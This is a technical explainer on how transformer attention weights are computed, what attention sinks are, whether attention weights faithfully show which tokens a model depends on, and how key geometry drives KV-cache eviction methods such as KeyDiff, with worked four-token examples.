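# Attention weights, key geometry and which tokens a transformer depends on

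## How attention weights are computed, and what it means to depend on a token

A transformer is the neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Attention is the part of the network that moves information between tokens. For each position in the text, it computes one attention weight for each token available at that position. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they are easy to read as a list of how much the model relied on each token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, already suggested in passing that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models".

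Deciding whether a large attention weight means that the model depends on a token requires knowing where the weight comes from, what it multiplies, and what happens to the result.

### One attention head, step by step

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and revises these vectors layer after layer. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head multiplies every hidden state by three matrices learned in training. This gives three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The query at one position and the key at another determine the attention weight between the two positions, and the value holds the information that passes from one to the other.

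The attention score of token j for position i is the scaled dot product of query and key:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The number of coordinates in a query or key is d. A dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, so it is large when two long vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposing directions. If the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, and dividing it by √d brings the variance back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues added this division because they suspected that large values would leave the next step with gradients too small to learn from. Their queries and keys each had 64 coordinates, so they divided by 8.

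The next step is the softmax, which turns scores into weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The sum runs over every token that position i may use, which in a language model means tokens 1 to i. A causal mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights are zero. Without the mask, the model could copy the next token during training instead of predicting it. Strictly, the attention score is the number before the softmax and the attention weight is the number after it, but many papers call the weight an "attention score".

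The head then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the products together. An output matrix converts the sum back to the size of a hidden state, and the layer adds the result to the hidden state at position i. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream, which is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and the layer adds their outputs together. Feed-forward layers sit between attention layers. They are small networks that process each position on its own and add their output to the same stream. A large model repeats this many times (GPT-3 has 96 layers), so it computes hundreds or thousands of separate sets of attention weights for a single prediction.

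Elhage and colleagues also point out that where a head takes information from is completely separable from what information it moves. Attention weights, which are computed from queries and keys, measure only where the information comes from. The value and output matrices determine what information the head moves.

Nothing described so far gives the head information about word order. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) identifies rotary position encoding as the most common remedy in standard multi-head attention. This method rotates each query and key, two coordinates at a time, by angles that grow with the token's position. The rotation does not change the vectors' lengths, and position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens (*Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding*, 2026).

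A language model writes one token at a time, and the causal mask prevents each new token from changing the keys and values of the tokens before it. Software therefore stores those keys and values in a KV cache and reuses them at every step. The cache holds a key and a value for every past token in every layer, so it grows with the text. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) name its memory use as one of the two main obstacles to running a model on an endless stream of text.

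### A head with four tokens

A head with two coordinates and four tokens is small enough to work out by hand. The query belongs to the fourth and latest token, so the mask hides none of the tokens. With the division by √d and any rotation already applied, the query is q = (1, 0), so each token's score is the first coordinate of its key.

| Token | Key | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
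| 1 | (2, 0.5) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.911 |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | −2 | 0.135 | 0.017 |
| 3 | (−1.5, 1.5) | −1.5 | 0.223 | 0.027 |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | −1 | 0.368 | 0.045 |

The exponentials add up to 8.115, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. Tokens 2, 3 and 4 have negative scores but still receive some weight, because an exponential is always positive. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all four scores would leave the weights unchanged. Token 1's score is 3 higher than token 4's, so its weight is about 20 times as large (e³ ≈ 20.1).

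Token 1 acts as an attention sink, a token, usually the first, that receives a large weight from most positions regardless of the text. Sinks are very common in real models. Xiao and colleagues, who coined the term, explain them by the softmax. The weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token matches the query well, so the surplus weight has to go to some token, and the first tokens are convenient because every later position can attend to them. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt to Llama 405B almost 80% of the attention goes to the marker that opens the text. In the example, token 1 has the shortest key of the four and gets the largest weight only because of its key's direction. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern in real first tokens, whose keys are unusually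 short but lie at a small angle to the queries.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token whose share of attention far exceeds its contribution to meaning or to the task. If that is right, the largest weight in many heads is the least suitable measure of how much the model relies on a token.

### Dependence as the effect of an intervention

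A model depends on a token, in the causal sense, if its output would have been different had the token been absent or different. Naim and Asher (2024) build their account of explanation on this idea in *On explaining with attention matrices*. They say that a property of the input faithfully explains a prediction if the input has that property and the model would not have made the prediction without it. An attention weight on its own describes one run of the model, so showing dependence takes at least one more run with the token removed or changed, or an argument about what that run would have shown.

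How much a model appears to depend on a token can also vary with whether one deletes the token or replaces it. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a long book with a cache that held only the latest 1,024 tokens. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens of the book alongside the latest 1,020, it fell to 5.40. When they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, it was 5.60. The model therefore depended heavily on having some tokens in the opening positions, but very little on which tokens they were.

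The four-token example shows why deletion does so much damage. Deleting token 1 reduces the denominator from 8.115 to 0.726. The other three weights therefore rise to 0.186, 0.307 and 0.506, about eleven times their previous values, even though those tokens have not changed.

A token can therefore matter at three levels, and it helps to keep them apart:

- its attention weight in a given head;
- its part in that head's output, which is the weight multiplied by whatever the value and output matrices make of the token;
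- its effect on the prediction, once every other head and layer has had its say.

A token can affect a head's output even if it contributes nothing to it. If the value vector of token 1 were zero, its weight would still be 0.911, but it would add nothing to the output. Deleting the token would still multiply the output by about eleven, because the other weights would grow. Barbero and colleagues found a similar case in one head of the model Gemma 7B, where the opening marker had the shortest value vector of all, so the head changes almost nothing when its weight is on that marker.

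The rest of the model can make a head's attention weights overstate or understate how much the prediction depends on a token. Later layers may ignore or cancel what the head wrote, or another head may have moved the same information by a different route. A token with almost no weight in that head may still affect the prediction through any other head.

### Faithful explanations and how to test them

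Researchers call an explanation of a neural network's output faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached that output, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge will act on it.

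Jacovi and Goldberg also reject testing faithfulness by showing people explanations and seeing whether they help. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested on the model itself. They also don't expect any method to be completely faithful, because explanations simplify and a counterexample always exists. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

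The simplest way to test whether a model depends on a token is to remove or mask the token, run the model again, and measure how much the output changes. This change is called the leave-one-out effect. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) calculate it as half the sum of the absolute changes in the output probabilities. If removing a token moves a classifier's output from 90% positive and 10% negative to 60% and 40%, the effect is 0.3.

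Leave-one-out can miss the influence of redundant evidence. Naim and Asher mention a film review that a model might classify as favourable because of several passages, any one of which would be enough. Deleting any one of them leaves the classification unchanged, so each passage has an effect near zero, although together they determine the result.

Two measures that handle tokens in groups get around some of this. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, define both in terms of the probability m that the model gives to the class it originally predicted. Write x for the full text and r for the tokens that the explanation ranks highest:

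comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much a model's confidence in its answer drops when the top-ranked tokens are deleted, and a large drop counts in the explanation's favour. Sufficiency measures the drop when only those tokens are kept, so a small drop is better. If a model is 90% sure of its answer on the full text, 30% sure after the deletion and 85% sure on the top tokens alone, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05, which are both good scores. Attention weights supply a ranking but no cut-off, so DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also score random rankings for comparison. This baseline is needed because deleting half of a text will usually disrupt a model's prediction, whichever half is deleted.

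Other studies compare whole orderings: they rank the tokens once by attention weight and once by measured effect, and ask how well the two rankings agree. The answer is a rank correlation, which runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). Spearman's rho, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tokens and dᵢ the difference between the two ranks of token i. Kendall's tau works with pairs. Count the pairs of tokens that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divide by the number of pairs.

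A sink can sharply lower either figure by itself. By weight, the four tokens of the example rank 1, 4, 3, 2. Suppose their effects on the prediction rank 4, 3, 2, 1. The two rankings put the three ordinary tokens in the same order, but the sink moves from top to bottom. The rank differences are then 3 for token 1 and 1 for each of the others, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 12 / 60 = −0.2. Three pairs agree and three disagree, so tau is 0. In a text of hundreds of tokens, one misplaced sink would barely change either figure, and the overall correlation could be high even though the largest weight was not on the token with the largest effect.

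### What rests on the answer

People act on attention weights in two quite different settings, one of which is explaining a model's decisions. A heatmap colours each word of a text by its weight. Jacovi and Goldberg treat such a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others, and say this claim assumes that each part contributes independently. Jain and Wallace show a heatmap of a scathing film review, using weights from a recurrent network with an attention layer on top. The word "waste" stands out, and they grant that it is tempting to hold it largely responsible for the negative verdict. They began a long dispute over whether that conclusion is justified. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) states the assumption behind such heatmaps, which is that the weight on a word faithfully measures how important that word was to the decision.

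Attention weights are also used to save memory. To keep the KV cache small, some systems evict (delete) the keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant, often judging by how little attention those tokens have received so far. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (2024) disputes that criterion in its title, where "score" means the weight. Unlike the ranking in a heatmap, this one doesn't have to convince a person, but the model must continue without the deleted entries.

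Both uses assume the same series of steps from queries and keys to the prediction. The directions and lengths of queries and keys determine the scores exactly. A looser idea is that one can guess which tokens will score highly from the keys alone, by how far each differs from the average key. A high score must then produce a large weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other tokens in the text. That weight must produce a large contribution, which also depends on the value it multiplies, and the contribution must still affect the prediction after passing through the rest of the network. A heatmap also assumes that the weight on a position reflects the importance of the word there. Tutek and Šnajder note that in the recurrent models they studied, each hidden state already contained information from the whole sequence. In a transformer, this mixing begins in the first layer. Eviction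 instead makes the further assumption that the model can later do without the tokens that get little attention now.

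## How the directions and lengths of keys and queries set attention scores

The dot product in the attention score equals the query's length times the key's length times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

sᵢⱼ = |qᵢ| × |kⱼ| × cos(qᵢ, kⱼ) / √d

Here |q| is the length of the query, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the four-token example, where the query has length 1 and the scaling is already in the numbers, the factors are:

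| Token | Key length | Cosine to the query | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.06 | 0.97 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.24 | −0.89 | −2 |
| 3 | 2.12 | −0.71 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 2.24 | −0.45 | −1 |

The key lengths differ by less than 10%, so almost all of the difference between the scores comes from the cosines.

The query's length multiplies every score at a given position, so changing it affects how unequal the tokens' weights are but not their ranking. In the example, doubling the query's length raises token 1's weight from 0.911 to 0.996, and halving it lowers the weight to 0.653.

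A key's length affects only its own token's score, and a longer key raises that score if the cosine is positive and lowers it if the cosine is negative. For example, if a query and a key both have length 4 and their cosine is −0.5, the score is 4 × 4 × −0.5 = −8, leaving out the scaling. Halving the key's length raises the score to −4, which multiplies its exponential, the weight before normalisation, by e⁴, or about 55. Shrinking the key further brings the score closer to 0 but never above it. Even so, a token that scores 0 gets about 75% of the attention if the other 1,000 tokens each score −8.

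### Why short keys often get high attention

Devoto, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Effective L2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression*, found that short keys usually receive large attention weights (which they call attention scores). In Llama-2-7b, the opening marker and full stops had high weights and much shorter keys than other tokens. To see how general this was, they deleted keys from longest to shortest and added up the attention weight lost. They compared this loss with the smallest possible loss, which comes from deleting the least-attended tokens first. The two losses were close in most layers, but not in the first two or in some around the twelfth.

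The pattern was strong enough to guide which keys to delete. When a Llama-2 model had to find one fact hidden in a long text, it kept 99% accuracy with only the shorter half of its keys. Keeping the longest keys instead reduced accuracy almost to zero, well below the accuracy with random deletion.

They noticed that short keys had a few large coordinates and were close to zero elsewhere. Setting those few coordinates to zero changed the attention maps a lot, while zeroing random ones did not. They guessed that these coordinates line up with a direction that many queries share.

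Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Filters*, gave an explanation that uses the sign of the cosine. For a fixed key, the average of q · k over many queries equals the mean query's dot product with that key:

average of q · k = |mean query| × |k| × cos(mean query, k)

In the vast majority of heads examined, keys point away from the mean query. The cosine between a key and the mean query is therefore negative, so a shorter key has a higher average score. Key length is only a rough guide to that score because it leaves out the angle. In most heads of Llama-3.2-1B, the projection of a key onto the main query direction matched the ranking of tokens by attention noticeably better than key length did.

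The same formula predicts that the rule reverses when the cosine is positive. *TriAttention* (2026), a paper on cache compression, describes what looks like an example, a head that generally attends more to distant tokens but gives little attention to the most distant one because that token's key is short. Position may also explain part of the original correlation. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that deleting long keys tends to keep the earlier tokens in prompts with several instructions, which suggests that those tokens have shorter keys. It also found that models followed instructions much worse with this method than with other compression methods.

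### Keys and queries form opposing clusters

*KEYDIFF* (Park, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measured the geometry of keys and queries in Llama-3.2-3B. In each head, most keys lie at a small angle to the mean key, and most queries lie at a small angle to the mean query. The cosine between the two means is negative in every head, so the typical score is low. Lengths vary little, so direction accounts for most of the variation in scores, and a key gets a large weight when it points away from the other keys and towards the mean query. The keys at the largest angles to the mean key did point towards the mean query, so cosine to the mean key is a candidate predictor of attention.

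The finding about lengths may not hold for other models. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) recorded keys in Qwen2.5-7B over a short prompt and 128 generated tokens, and found that their lengths were far from uniform. It infers that a longer key gets more attention from any query not at right angles to it, but this is true only when the cosine of the angle between them is positive.

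Park and colleagues also set out to prove that a key with a large weight must point roughly the same way as the query. The proof replaces the key's length with an upper limit, a step that fails if the cosine is negative. A tiny key pointing directly away from the query is a counterexample, since among 1,000 keys that score −8 it still takes about 75% of the weight. Their other theorem holds. If a key has cosine β > 0 to the query and the mean key has cosine α < 0 to it, then

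cos(key, mean key) ≤ 1 − (β − α)² / 2

For example, with β = 0.5 and α = −0.5, the key's cosine similarity to the mean key is at most 0.5. A key that points towards the query must therefore differ from the mean key, but the theorem doesn't imply that every key that differs from it points towards the query.

The mean key has no effect on the weights. Each key is the mean key plus a deviation, and the query's dot product with the mean key adds the same amount to every score, which the softmax cancels. In the four-token example, the mean key is (−0.625, 1.25), and subtracting it from all four keys raises every score by 0.625 but leaves the weights unchanged. A very short key has a large deviation. If most keys are close to the mean key and one is near the origin, that key's deviation is roughly the mean key reversed, which points towards the queries.

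In earlier work on how this geometry forms, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tracked the mean query and mean key through the training of MultiBERT, a model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. The two means drifted along a shared line, in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last ones. Attention became concentrated on fewer tokens as training went on. The means were therefore opposed in only some of MultiBERT's layers, unlike in Llama-3.2-3B.

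Attention sinks may be the reason for the difference. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that queries in standard language models gather near the first token's key so that it can collect attention, and that training pushes the other keys away so that they don't draw attention away from it. The paper compares these models with sink-suppressed models, which weaken attention sinks by gating attention or providing a separate sink. In the sink-suppressed models, the first key had no special position, and queries and keys were spread out without the two opposing groups.

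### What rotary encoding does to the clusters

With rotary encoding, where queries and keys point depends on whether one measures before or after the rotation. *TriAttention* measured before it, using the ratio

R = |mean query| / mean length of a query

R is close to 1 if all the queries point the same way and close to 0 if they point in all directions. In Qwen3-8B, it averaged about 0.98 on mathematics, programming and chat alike, and it was above 0.95 in about 90% of heads. For queries of equal length, R is the average cosine to the mean query, so 0.98 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees.

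Each pair of coordinates f turns at its own speed ω_f, so the score breaks up into one length-times-cosine product per pair:

s = Σ_f |q_f| × |k_f| × cos(ω_f Δ + φ_f) / √d

Here Δ is the distance between the two tokens, and φ_f is the angle between the query and key in coordinate pair f before rotation. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, so a query and key that point in opposite directions in that pair at distance 0 are almost perfectly aligned at distance 3. With common settings and 128 coordinates, the slowest pair takes about 8,700 tokens to turn by one radian, so a query and key can stay opposed in the slow pairs for thousands of tokens.

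If every query and key were exactly at its mean, the score would depend only on distance. *TriAttention* tested this by predicting scores from the means alone. Across the heads of three models, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.5, with most heads between about 0.6 and 0.9. A good part of the variation in scores within a head therefore comes from how far away a token is, not what it is. The test used distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which gives nearby tokens as much weight as the far more numerous distant ones.

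Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, measured keys and queries before and after rotation in Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B and OLMo-7B. Before rotation, keys and queries formed tight, separate clusters, and the cosines between them were slightly negative on average. Rotation loosened the clusters but made the cosines more negative on texts no longer than those used in training. On longer texts, the cosines rose. In one plotted Llama3 head, the key and query clusters overlapped completely at 64,000 tokens. They argue that such models break down on very long texts because the clusters lose their separation, so ordinary keys begin to align with queries by accident and the sink no longer collects the spare attention.

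### How a sink gets its key

A sink has to score well against almost any query, so its key must be nearly the same whatever the text. Several studies trace this near-constant key to the first token's hidden state. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early feed-forward layers write enormous values into a few of that state's coordinates. Before computing queries and keys, each layer rescales every hidden state to a standard length, which shrinks all the other coordinates almost to nothing. A hidden state of (100, 1, −1, 1) becomes about (2, 0.02, −0.02, 0.02), and almost any other state with 100 as its first coordinate becomes nearly the same vector. The key matrix then turns this nearly constant input into a nearly constant key.

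*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traced the same process in the second layer of a model, where one coordinate dominated the first token's rescaled state, so that token's key was close to a single row of the key matrix. In certain heads, that row aligned with the main direction of the query matrix, so those heads tend to produce queries that match the sink whatever the input.

Experiments with meaningless text support this account. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* measured the share of heads with an attention sink, meaning that the first token received more than 30% of the attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, the share was 99% on natural text, 91% on random tokens, and zero on a single repeated token. The paper proves that in models like this one all the repeated tokens have identical hidden states, so the first key no longer differs from the rest. In GPT2-XL,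 which adds a learned vector for each position, 62% of heads still had a sink on repeated tokens.

Researchers agree that the sink's key is short but disagree about why its score is high. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* attributes the score to a large cosine between the first key and the queries. *SinkRouter* (2026) also attributes it to direction, because the key is too short for its length to produce a high positive score. Wertheimer and colleagues place the key near the origin, so its dot product with every query is close to 0, which is higher than the other keys' negative scores. Both accounts are based partly on versions of Llama3-8B. The disagreement matters less for the attention weights than it seems to, because in both accounts the sink's key differs from the mean key in the direction of the queries.

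A sink's score also sets the level that another token's score must exceed to get more attention than the sink. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening marker. They argue that models learn such defaults because these limit how much information tokens exchange. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the change spread much further through Gemma 7B's hidden states without the opening marker.

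### Scoring a key before the query exists

If queries stay in a stable cluster, one can estimate how much attention a key will get from queries that the model hasn't computed yet. Suppose a future query q follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. For a fixed key k, the score x = q · k / √d is also Gaussian, with mean m = μ · k / √d and variance v = kᵀΣk / d.

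The softmax uses exp(x), so what one needs is the average of exp(x). Multiplying exp(x) by the Gaussian density gives the exponent on the left, and completing the square gives the right:

x − (x − m)² / 2v = m + v/2 − (x − m − v)² / 2v

The last term describes another Gaussian with the same variance, centred on m + v. Its total probability is 1, so it drops out of the average, leaving exp(m + v/2). Written out in full:

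average of exp(q · k / √d) = exp( μ · k / √d + kᵀΣk / 2d )

*Expected Attention* (Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou, 2025) calculates this for every key in the cache and divides each result by the total to get an expected weight. The first term in the exponent is the key's alignment with the mean query, which *Q-Filters* also uses. The second term is larger for keys that lie along directions in which queries vary a lot, because an occasional very good match raises the average of the exponential more than a very bad one lowers it. This term also grows with the square of the key's length, so it favours longer keys, contrary to the short-key rule.

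In the four-token example, if the query's first coordinate is always 1 and its second has mean 0 and variance 1, the second term is half the square of each key's second coordinate. The exponents become 2.125, −1.5, −0.375 and 1, and the expected weights are 0.698, 0.019, 0.057 and 0.226. Token 4 now has five times the weight it had for the single query (1, 0), because its key has the largest second coordinate.

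These estimates differ from the true average weights because the method averages each exponential before dividing, whereas a model divides for each query separately. Token 4's true average weight is about 0.09, less than half the estimate, because the queries that give it the highest scores also raise the denominator. The estimates still put the four tokens in the right order, which is what eviction requires, but the method doesn't guarantee this in general.

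The formula also requires the queries to be close to Gaussian. An average of exponentials is especially sensitive to outliers. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou plotted the queries for Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B and found single-peaked, roughly Gaussian shapes, although the hidden states behind them had a few extreme outliers. Future queries must also resemble the past ones used to estimate μ and Σ. During generation, the method estimates both from the latest 128 hidden states, so a change of topic could make the estimates out of date.

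Rotary encoding requires one more approximation because the mean query rotates with position. The method averages the rotation matrices for the next 512 positions and applies the result to μ and Σ. Averaging nearly cancels the fast-rotating coordinate pairs, so the estimate loses most of their contribution and understates how much future queries will vary. On a text of about 5,000 tokens, with statistics from the first 1,000, the expected weights still correlated strongly with the real ones in the plotted Llama3.1-8B heads.

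*Rethinking KV Cache Eviction via a Unified Information-Theoretic Objective* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also treats future queries as Gaussian, but weights each key only by its match with the mean of past queries. *TriAttention* keeps the rotation exact by scoring each key against the mean query at a series of future distances and then averaging the scores. It also adds a term that grows with key length and has more weight where queries are spread out, much like the variance term in the Gaussian formula. *The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) supports the general approach by proving that once attention can pick out individual tokens, knowing the distribution of future queries allows much more accurate compression than knowing nothing about them.

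## Cosine similarity to the mean key as a predictor of attention

*Q-Filters*, *Expected Attention* and *TriAttention* all need a sample of queries to estimate which keys will get high attention from later queries. KeyDiff, an eviction method that Park and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, needs only the keys. It keeps the tokens whose keys point in unusual directions and deletes the rest, on the assumption that these are the keys that get attention.

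### From pairwise similarity to the mean key

Park and colleagues designed KeyDiff for phones and other devices with little memory. Such a device can't hold the keys and values of a long prompt, so the model reads the prompt in blocks, usually of 128 tokens, and deletes entries from the KV cache after each block. A method that ranks tokens by attention weight has to choose which tokens to delete before the queries of later blocks exist, and it can't recover a deleted token that matters for a later block. Park and colleagues therefore wanted a score that doesn't depend on the queries so far.

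They found a candidate by plotting the cosine between every pair of keys and comparing it with a plot of the attention weights, for the first 64 tokens of a text in two heads of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The keys least similar to the rest (the 4th and 15th in one head, the 1st in the other) had high attention weights for every query they examined. Attention sinks aren't always at the start of a text, but the plots suggested that one could find them from the keys alone.

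To score a key, Park and colleagues add up its cosines to all n keys in the cache:

total similarity of key i = Σⱼ cos(kᵢ, kⱼ)

The tokens with the lowest totals stay. Computed directly, a cache of 10,000 tokens requires 100 million cosines, but there is a much cheaper way to get the same ranking. Write k̂ for a key rescaled to length 1, so that the cosine between two keys is just the dot product of their rescaled versions, and write μ for the average of all the rescaled keys. Then

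Σⱼ k̂ᵢ · k̂ⱼ = k̂ᵢ · Σⱼ k̂ⱼ = n × (k̂ᵢ · μ) = n × |μ| × cos(kᵢ, μ)

n and |μ| are the same for every key, so the key with the lowest total also has the lowest cosine to μ. Finding this key requires computing one cosine per key.

In their experiments, Park and colleagues computed the mean key without first rescaling the keys. Long keys therefore count for more in the mean, but this hardly affected accuracy. On LongBench, a benchmark of 21 long-document tasks, Llama-3.2-3B with a cache of 2,048 tokens had an average score of 35.09 with the mean key and 35.24 with the pairwise totals. Measuring closeness to the mean key by straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity reduced the average score to 13.68.

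The average covers only the keys still in the cache. After many rounds of deletion, most of the remaining keys from earlier blocks were kept because they were unusual, so the average drifts away from the mean key of the full text.

Park and colleagues also present KeyDiff as a way to keep the most varied set of keys that fits in memory, defined as the set with the smallest sum of cosines between its members. Testing every set would take too long, so they replace the average of the kept keys with the average of all keys, arguing that a sample's average tends towards the overall one. That is true of a random sample, but KeyDiff picks keys because they differ from the average. Suppose eight keys point east and two point north. The mean key has a cosine of 0.97 with the eastern keys and 0.24 with the northern ones. If there is room for two keys, KeyDiff keeps both northern ones, which are identical,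 although one of each would be more varied. KeyDiff therefore measures how unusual a key is, not whether it duplicates another kept key. In the heads that Park and colleagues plotted, the keys it kept were nonetheless more spread out than those kept by two other methods.

KeyDiff works well as an eviction method on Llama models. On LongBench, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 49.74 with its full cache and 49.55 when KeyDiff limited the cache to 8,192 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it averaged 45.06 with KeyDiff, 38.45 with SnapKV, the best of the tested methods that rank tokens by attention weight, and 27.52 when the cache kept the tokens with the shortest keys.

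### The four-token example

The mean key in the four-token example, (−0.625, 1.25), has length 1.40. For token 1, the dot product with the mean key is 2 × (−0.625) + 0.5 × 1.25 = −0.625. Dividing by the two lengths, 2.06 and 1.40, gives a cosine of −0.22. The same calculation for the other tokens gives:

| Token | Cosine to the mean key | Rank by KeyDiff | Attention weight | Rank by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
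| 1 | −0.22 | 1 | 0.911 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.017 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.027 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 4 | 0.045 | 2 |

KeyDiff correctly ranks the sink first but ranks the other three tokens in reverse order of attention. With room for two tokens, it would keep token 2, which gets the least attention, and delete token 4, which gets the most after the sink. The rank differences are 0, 2, 0 and 2, so Spearman's rho is 1 − 6 × 8 / 60 = 0.2, or −1 if the sink is excluded.

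The result depends on the query. If the query were (1, −2), the four scores would be 1, −4, −4.5 and −5, and KeyDiff's ranking would be perfect. That query points directly away from the mean key, while the original query (1, 0) is 63 degrees from that direction. KeyDiff ranks keys without using the query, so the same ranking can be right for one query and wrong for another.

### What the correlation of 0.94 measures

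Park and colleagues tested the link between unusual keys and attention more broadly by calculating Spearman's rho in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used prompts from the LongBench version of MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, and averaged the results over randomly chosen prompts. They call the other variable "attention scores", a term they use throughout for the weights. A positive rho means that keys less similar to the others get more attention. Their figures by layer are:

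| Layers | Spearman's rho, in order |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.90, 0.96, 0.93, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.96, 0.96 |
| 9–16 | 0.95, 0.96, 0.96, 0.96, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 |
| 17–24 | 0.93, 0.94, 0.93, 0.93, 0.93, 0.91, 0.91, 0.90 |

The mean rho is 0.94, which is very high for a predictor that ignores the query. The sink can't account for this, because moving one token from the top of a ranking of n tokens to the bottom reduces rho by only 6/(n + 1). Nearly all the MuSiQue prompts in LongBench are longer than 8,000 tokens, so the reduction is less than 0.001. The correlation must therefore come from thousands of ordinary tokens, unlike in the four-token example, where KeyDiff gets only the sink right.

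The same arithmetic means that a high rho says little about the most attended tokens. Suppose a predictor puts the most attended fraction f of all tokens at the very bottom and everything else in perfect order. For a long text,

ρ ≈ 1 − 6f(1 − f)

With f = 0.01, rho is 0.94, so a predictor could rank the 80 most attended of 8,000 tokens last and still match Park and colleagues' average. Those 80 tokens could hold most of the attention in a head, but rho weights them no more than any other 80. KeyDiff doesn't fail this badly, since it finds sinks and does well on LongBench. The share of attention weight on the tokens that KeyDiff keeps would be a more direct test.

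**Pooling over queries and heads.** Each key receives a separate weight from every query that can attend to it, so ranking the tokens requires combining these weights. Park and colleagues don't explain how they did this. If they averaged over queries, as seems likely, then the 0.94 figure applies to a token's average weight, which can be low even if the token matters a great deal to one query. In a prompt of 8,000 tokens, a token that gets half of one query's weight and nothing from the others averages about 0.00006, half the overall average of 0.000125. Answering a question about a single fact in a long document may depend on such a token.

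They would also have had to combine heads, because three query heads share each set of keys in this model. They average the weights of heads that share keys when they test rival methods, but they don't say whether they did so here. Averaging removes differences between queries that KeyDiff can't predict, so a correlation calculated on averages can be much higher than the typical correlation for a single query in a single head.

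**Position.** Early tokens are visible to more queries than late ones, which can create a correlation even if no query prefers any token. Suppose each query in a four-token text spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it can see. Token 1 gets all of the first query's weight, half of the second's, a third of the third's and a quarter of the fourth's, which adds up to 2.08. The totals for tokens 2, 3 and 4 are 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. Dividing each total by the number of queries that can see the token gives averages of 0.52, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25. These still decrease with position because early queries spread their weight over fewer tokens.

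This would distort the correlation if cosine to the mean key also changed with position, and rotary encoding gives a reason to expect that it does. A KV cache normally stores keys after rotation. Suppose that all keys point the same way in one pair of coordinates before rotation, and that this pair turns by 120 degrees over the whole text. The mean key then points the same way as the middle token's key in that pair, and the first and last keys are each 60 degrees from it, with a cosine of 0.5. In such pairs, tokens at both ends of the text look unusual only because of their position. The same tokens often receive more attention. *Speculative Prefill* (2025), a paper on processing prompts faster, describes a bias towards the first few tokens and another towards the most recent.

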